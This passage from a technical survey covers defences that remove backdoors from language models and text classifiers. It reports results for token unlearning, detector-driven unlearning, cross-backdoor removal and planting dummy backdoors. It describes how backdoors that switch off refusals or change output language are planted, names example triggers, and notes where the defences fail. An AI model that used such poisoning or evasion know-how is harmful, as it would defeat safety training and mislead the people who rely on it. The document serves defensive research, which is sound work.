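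The first method switched off attention heads, the units that move information between words, starting with those that contributed most to the backdoor. With 32 heads off, the usual attack success rate for Llama 2 fell to about 65%. But many of the answers not counted as successful attacks were still refusals in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When every refusal was counted, the rate was still about 99%.

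The second method subtracted a vector from the activations in one layer. To judge it, the study sorted answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and computed

$$1-\frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

This measure is zero if the model answers triggered questions as well as ordinary ones. After the repair, Llama 2 gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered questions, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the measure was 54%. For Qwen2.5 it was 72%. By the exact-sentence measure, the same repairs appeared to remove about 95% of the backdoor from Llama 2 and 75% from Qwen2.5.

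Tuning the repair on attack success would also have led a defender to choose the wrong layer for Llama 2. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 made the exact sentence appear least often, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

Another language model sorted the answers, and its labels were about as accurate as a person's on a sample of 280. But the experiment covered only one trigger and one kind of attacker's answer, and a refusal is unusually easy to replace with a near copy. A backdoor that made the model insert harmful code, for example, would need a different test of whether normal behaviour had returned.

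### What a defender can measure

Most of these measures require the trigger, which the defender usually doesn't have.

| Measure | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Clean inputs | Damage to one class |
| Accuracy by class | Many clean inputs per class | Damage to rare inputs within a class |
| Attack success rate | The trigger and the target class | Other wrong answers; an easily restored backdoor |
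| Accuracy or answer quality on triggered inputs | The trigger and a way to judge answers | An easily restored backdoor |
| Brief retraining | The trigger, the target class and a clean network for comparison | Traces that take longer training to restore |
| Backdoor Existence Coefficient | The trigger, the backdoored network and a clean one | How easily the backdoor would return |

A defender with only clean data can check some of what the network lost, but can't directly check whether any of the backdoor remains. For that, they have to rely on other people's tests of the method, which may have used attacks unlike the one in their network.

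#### Whether leftovers matter if nobody retrains the model

One could reasonably object that a backdoor that returns only after more training is harmless if nobody trains the network again. Zhu and colleagues' definition of complete unlearning supports this objection. It compares only the outputs of the purified and never-poisoned models, so a network could meet the definition and still relearn the backdoor quickly.

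Min and colleagues reply that people often train purified models further to adapt them to new tasks. The owner may not control that training or check the data for triggers. This matters most when someone publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model.

Tests that change the inputs are a stronger reply because they leave the weights alone. In the 2026 tests, such changes raised the average attack success rate after Shared Adversarial Unlearning from 10.8% to 45.7%. Min and colleagues found that the changes they computed had little effect on a network that had never had a backdoor, so ordinary sensitivity to small changes doesn't explain the result. Some remnants of a backdoor can therefore be harmful even if the weights stay fixed.

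Some leftovers seem to matter only if someone retrains the network. After a repair that fine-tuned the network with the real trigger, the Refool attack's success rate rose to 70.8% with retraining but only to 4.3% with changed inputs. An owner who keeps the weights private and never updates them might reasonably accept such leftovers, especially if removing them would also remove task features. An owner who plans to release the model has more reason to give up some clean accuracy for a repair that withstands retraining.

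## What to keep when the backdoored network is a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. An attacker can therefore make a trigger produce a behaviour instead of a label. For example, a few odd words in an English text might make the model continue in French. The owner still wants the model to write French when asked, so unlearning should remove only the link between the trigger and the switch to French.

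Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the backdoored model continues text $x$ with $y$, let $p'$ be the same for the purified model, and let $x+t$ be the text with the trigger added. For every text $x$ without the trigger, the defender wants

$$p'(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x),\qquad p'(y\mid x+t)=p(y\mid x)$$

The first condition covers French texts as well as English ones, so it protects the model's French. The second makes the model continue a triggered text as if the trigger weren't there. This is easy to picture when the trigger is a few meaningless words, but harder when it is a writing style or consists of common words, because the defender can't remove it without changing the rest of the text.

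### Replacing suspicious word embeddings

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers read. BERT has 30,522 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) looks for triggers in the embeddings. As in Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defender trains a text classifier on data that may contain poison. The paper found that the embeddings of trigger tokens changed more during training than those of other tokens. For a rare-word trigger, the difference was nearly ten times larger when the rest of the network was frozen and only the embeddings were trained.

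Backdoor Token Unlearning (BTU) searches for such tokens in three rounds.

1. Train only the embeddings and flag the tokens that move furthest.
2. Do the same in a smaller network that has only the embeddings and the output layer.
3. Take the tokens flagged in round 2 out of the data and repeat round 2, which helps to expose more complex triggers.

The defender could then replace each flagged embedding with that of the padding token, a meaningless filler that brings short texts up to a common length. But this would erase everything the model knew about the word, so BTU replaces only the numbers that changed a lot. If $e_i$ and $e'_i$ are the $i$-th number of a flagged embedding before and after training, and $q_i$ is the padding token's number, the repaired value is

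$$e^{\text{new}}_i=\begin{cases} e'_i & \text{if } |e'_i-e_i|<\bar d\\ q_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance that a token's whole embedding moved. This is a strict test, because a single number has to move as far as the average token's entire list. Afterwards the defender fine-tunes the network on a little clean data.

The table shows attack success rates for BERT before and after BTU on film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OLID) and news topics (AG News). The sentence-structure attack is HiddenKiller.

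| Dataset | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Biblical style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% → 6.0% | 100% → 5.5% | 54.7% → 6.8% | 90.5% → 24.4% |
| OLID | 100% → 4.0% | 100% → 5.2% | 52.3% → 5.3% | 97.6% → 12.8% |
| AG News | 100% → 0.8% | 100% → 1.6% | 73.7% → 11.5% | 100% → 37.4% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. When the attacker poisoned only 0.7% of the film reviews with a fixed sentence, BTU cut the attack's success rate to 7.4%, while six other defences left it between 38% and 97%.

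Sentence structure was the hardest trigger. Jiang and colleagues note that the poisoned texts often contain conjunctions such as "when" and "if", which are also necessary in ordinary texts. Some of the 24.4% on film reviews may come from the awkward rewriting, as in the tests of Robust Gradient Ascent. The result on news topics is harder to explain this way, because a rival defence called CUBE reduced the same attack to 3.9%, although it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

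A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how many tokens BTU should flag, because flagging more helps against one kind of trigger but hurts with another. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the share of flagged tokens, the success rate of the sentence-structure attack on film reviews fell from 24.8% to 16.0%. For the fixed-sentence attack, the same change brought no further protection and lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 87.6%.

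In one comparison, they replaced the suspicious embeddings with BERT's embeddings from before any poisoning, and the fixed-sentence attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. The later layers had evidently learned to respond to those words, so the clean embeddings still activated the backdoor. The padding values prevent that response, so BTU mostly blocks the trigger and leaves the learned response in place. The model also loses part of the meaning of every flagged word.

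### Unlearning the texts that a detector flags

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DUP*, consider a defender who has downloaded a backdoored text classifier and has a small clean dataset but not the classifier's training data. A detector examines texts as users submit them, and the defender makes the model unlearn its response to the ones the detector flags.

The detector adds two scores. One measures how far a text's internal features lie from the usual range of clean texts, much as InstantForget does for images, using the three layers that separate the classes best. The other score concerns how the features change from one layer to the next. If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the singular values of these changes, from largest to smallest, it is

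$$\frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}$$

which is close to 1 when nearly all the change lies along one direction. The defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags about 5% of clean texts.

DUP then uses distillation, which normally trains a student network to copy a teacher's answers, in reverse. The teacher is the backdoored model and the student starts as a copy of it. The student minimises

$$-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{student}}(x')\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x')\big)+\lambda_2\,\ell\big(p_{\text{student}}(x),y\big)$$

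where $x'$ is a flagged text and $x$ a clean one with its correct label $y$. The first term rewards disagreement with the backdoored model on flagged texts. The second keeps the student correct on clean ones. When Hu and colleagues dropped the second term, accuracy collapsed, and when they dropped the first, the backdoor largely survived. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a small set of added weights.

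The table gives results on film reviews for BERT and for Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters. "Missed" is the share of triggered texts that the detector failed to flag.

| Trigger | BERT: missed | BERT: attack success / clean accuracy | Qwen2.5: missed | Qwen2.5: attack success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.0% | 1.6% / 89.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% / 91.2% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.0% | 0.2% / 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% / 83.5% |
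| Biblical style | 32.1% | 5.8% / 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% / 87.3% |
| Sentence structure | 44.0% | 5.5% / 89.1% | 13.1% | 0.0% / 84.0% |

In BERT, the detector missed almost a third of the texts in biblical style and 44% of those with the trigger structure. Unlearning still reduced the success rates of both attacks to below 6%, so the student must have learned something from the flagged texts that carried over to the missed ones.

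Some of these attack success rates look too low. After the repair, Qwen2.5 misclassified about 16% of clean reviews in two of the four cases. If it treated triggered reviews like clean ones, it should give some of them the attacker's label by mistake, but it never did. The trigger probably now pushes reviews towards the opposite label, which is the trigger shifting that Robust Gradient Ascent tries to prevent. Hu and colleagues did not report accuracy on triggered texts, which would show whether this happened.

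The distillation term gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a business article contains a trigger for "sport", and the teacher gives probabilities of 98% for sport, 1.5% for business and 0.5% for world. A student certain of "business" would have a divergence of ln(1/0.015) = 4.2, and one certain of "world" would have ln(1/0.005) = 5.3. The objective therefore rewards "world", to which the backdoored model gave the lowest probability, more than the right answer, "business". Training on clean texts also moves the student towards sensible answers, but no term specifies the right answer for a triggered text.

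DUP has two further weaknesses. Its detector wrongly flags unusual clean texts, which are the most likely to contain rare task features, and the student then learns to diverge from the teacher's correct answers on them. The defender also cannot start unlearning until triggered texts arrive, so somebody must already have used the backdoor.

### Removing one backdoor can remove others

An owner who has only the model and some ordinary text can use neither method. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (June 2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that training a model to ignore one trigger often made it ignore others too, which might help such an owner.

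They used six models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 and Gaperon with 1 and 8 billion. Each model had up to eight backdoors, in four classes.

| Class | Backdoors | What the model does after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | French, German | Continues in that language |
| Sentiment | Positive, negative | Describes something in that tone |
| Fixed sentence | Bob, Alice | Writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
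| Letter case | Upper, lower | Continues in capitals or in lower case |

Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. Fifty training steps were usually enough to plant the backdoors, with 1% of the samples poisoned for each. The Gaperon family of English and French models already had the two language backdoors, which its developers had planted during pre-training. Nine of the 48 model-backdoor combinations worked only weakly, and most of these were letter-case backdoors.

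To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the backdoor's trigger after 25 to 50 words and left the rest unchanged, so the model learned to continue the text normally after the trigger. They trained a control model the same way but without triggers.

They then added each trigger to 1,000 new texts and automatically checked what the model wrote next. In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The control kept all its backdoors, so extra training on clean text doesn't explain the effect.

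The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. In the larger Llama model, Bob and Alice still worked almost every time after backdoors from other classes were removed, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. In both Gaperon models, Bob's success rate stayed constant through all the other removals. However, removing a fixed sentence did weaken some other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a behaviour does.

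The effect also occurred between backdoors from different training stages. In the larger Gaperon model, both language backdoors dated from pre-training, and removing either one removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the team had planted much later. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

All the triggers were three odd words in a row, so the effect may come partly from the models learning to ignore any such sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bob's trigger has the same form and usually survived. In one test, the team instead used ten owl emojis as the trigger for positive sentiment. Removing that backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. It is unclear how far the effect would extend to a trigger that is a style or a common phrase.

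#### Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues suspected that a removal spreads when it changes the network in much the same way as removing the other backdoor directly would. To test this, they measured how much each part of the network changes. The parts are the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Let $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the activation of part $\ell$ at the last token of text $x$ before a removal, and $h_k^{(\ell)}(x)$ the same after $k$ steps. The average shift is

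$$\bar d^{(\ell)}_{k}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_k^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

where δ is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two activations. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between removing backdoor $b'$ and removing backdoor $b$ is

$$\mathrm{CASD}^{k}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\Big|\,\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b',k}(D_b)-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b,\text{final}}(D_b)\,\Big|$$

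where $D_b$ contains texts with $b$'s trigger. Suppose a network has three parts and removing French directly shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing German shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same texts, the CASD is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing Bob shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0, it is 0.8.

A low CASD went with a low attack success rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, was between 0.87 and 0.96 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. There seemed to be a threshold, since a backdoor kept working as CASD fell and then failed abruptly. Measuring the shifts by ordinary distance instead of angle gave similar results in most models, but the correlation for the larger Qwen model fell from 0.90 to 0.73.

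Part of this correlation is expected. Every removal starts at a high CASD with the other backdoors intact, and a model can't stop switching to French without changing its activations on French-triggered texts. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that moved a head equally far in opposite directions would count as identical. Bouger and colleagues call CASD a proxy. The evidence supports their account of why removal spreads, but a defender can't use CASD to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because computing it requires that backdoor's trigger.

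#### What happened to general abilities

The team also tested the models on three English benchmarks: ARC-Easy (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Removal itself did little harm. In five of the six models, no score moved by more than about a point. In the smallest Llama model, MMLU fell from 36.4 to about 34.3 after the team removed Bob or Alice, but it also fell to 33.9 in the control.

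The training that planted the backdoors did more damage. The smaller Qwen model's MMLU score dropped from 60.3 to 54.0, and the larger one's from 74.7 to 70.0. Bouger and colleagues attribute these drops to the further training on web text, not to the backdoors themselves. A defender who planted backdoors in the same way would face the same loss.

None of these benchmarks measures French or German. After removing the French backdoor, the team did not test whether the model could still write French when asked, which is the ability the first condition is meant to protect. The removal data doesn't protect that ability either, because its texts are in English. A model could fit that data by becoming slightly less likely to write French in every context.

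### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Bouger and colleagues propose using the effect as a defence. A developer would plant known backdoors during pre-training and remove them later, hoping to remove any that an attacker had added. The owner of a finished model could also plant and remove backdoors after training. The Gaperon result is a small test of this second version, since removing a backdoor the researchers had planted weakened two that were already there.

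Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They started with models that stopped refusing harmful requests when an unknown trigger was present. They used 200 examples to plant a second backdoor with the same effect and the trigger "BadMagic", then trained the model on 200 examples to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic". The table shows how often the unknown trigger still worked in Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The middle column shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on refusals.

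| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Planting and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Question structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The middle column shows that extra safety training alone doesn't explain the result. BTU handled the sentence-structure trigger worst, but this method had little difficulty with it, probably because it targets the backdoor's behavior and doesn't need to find the words that set it off. Results for Qwen2.5 and Mistral were similar. The quality of ordinary answers, which another language model scored out of ten, rose slightly for Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 for Mistral. The success rate counts any answer without a refusal phrase, so a low rate doesn't show that the model answers well. The study of answer quality found the same for other repairs.

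However, the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult. Removing it also removed unknown backdoors that produced the same insult, but it did not reliably restore refusals. In the Bob and Alice case, the two sentences differed and removal carried over poorly. A defender may need to guess the exact sentence to remove a fixed-sentence backdoor.

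An earlier version of the method, however, worked without knowledge of the attacker's aim. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two triggers that produced a neutral phrase, "What can I say", unrelated to that aim. They also trained the model to represent the two triggers similarly in its last layer, then taught it to respond normally to both. The average success rate of unknown backdoors in a sentiment task fell to 4.4% across three models, and clean accuracy stayed within about half a point. After ordinary fine-tuning, average success rates were still 41% to 90%. This version may work without knowledge of the aim because it makes the triggers' representations similar, but nobody has compared it with Iwahana and colleagues' method on the same models.

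Lin and colleagues found a sign that planting new backdoors changes the unknown one. Before planting, disabling a single attention head in the most important layer reduced the attacker's success rate by about 40% on average. Afterwards, the most important layer was the one that the planted triggers used, and disabling one head there reduced the success rate by about 94%. Planting had apparently moved the unknown backdoor into the same part of the network as the new ones, which would explain why removing the new ones also removed the unknown one.

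The proposal looks most useful against an aim that defenders can guess, such as switching off refusals. It gives no assurance in a particular case, because a defender can check whether the planted trigger still works but not the unknown one. There is also little evidence on attackers who prepare for the defence. Lin and colleagues tried a backdoor that first refuses and then gives the harmful answer, and their method cut its success rate to zero in both models they tested. Iwahana and colleagues did not test a prepared attacker. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes, which would challenge the method more directly.

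### When a trigger shares heads with a wanted ability

Removal spreads from one backdoor to others because they share parts of the network, but they may also share those parts with ordinary abilities. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for such sharing in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran the model on English texts with a fake trigger, replaced one attention head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. This identified the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger. They found the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German the same way, using texts in that language instead of triggers.

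They measured the overlap between two sets of heads $A$ and $B$ by the Jaccard index,

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. For sets of ten, this means that three to six heads were in both. Chance would give an index below 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, relied on many of the same heads, so the heads probably didn't arise from the poisoning.

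Disabling the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. It made almost no difference to French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce French. Deleting the shared heads is therefore a poor defense, since it damages ordinary German along with the German backdoor and leaves the French backdoor almost unchanged in the larger models.

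The sharing may not extend through the whole network. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger words at the last position in the text. Through much of the middle of the network, a simple classifier trained to recognise French in the activations still classifies the triggered text as English. The signal is turned into French words only at the last layer, by a feed-forward block that also handles ordinary French.

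In the two-step cat classifier, the defender could remove the trigger's own feature before it reached the step the trigger shared with the task. A defender might likewise break the trigger's link to French in the early or middle layers and leave the last layer unchanged. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the trigger by corrupting the last position at any layer, but this sometimes made the model write nonsense, and they did not measure the damage to its French. They also found no stable direction for French in the middle layers, so it isn't certain that the signals for the trigger and for French are separate there.

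When removing one backdoor also removes others, the risk to wanted abilities depends on what the backdoors have in common. If they share a mechanism that detects a trigger and changes the output, a defender can remove it without harming the model's French. If French and German triggers fail together because training has weakened the heads that choose the output language, the model may lose part of an ability its owner wants. The link between the language and letter-case backdoors favours the first explanation, since writing German and writing in lower case have little in common, but the overlapping heads mean the second is still possible. Measuring how well the purified models predict ordinary French and German text would help to decide between them.

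A watermark is a harder case, because the owner wants to keep both the trigger and the behaviour. A method that removes unknown backdoors could easily remove the watermark too. *BackFlush* (2026) also adds data and then unlearns it, aiming to remove unknown backdoors while preserving the owner's watermark.
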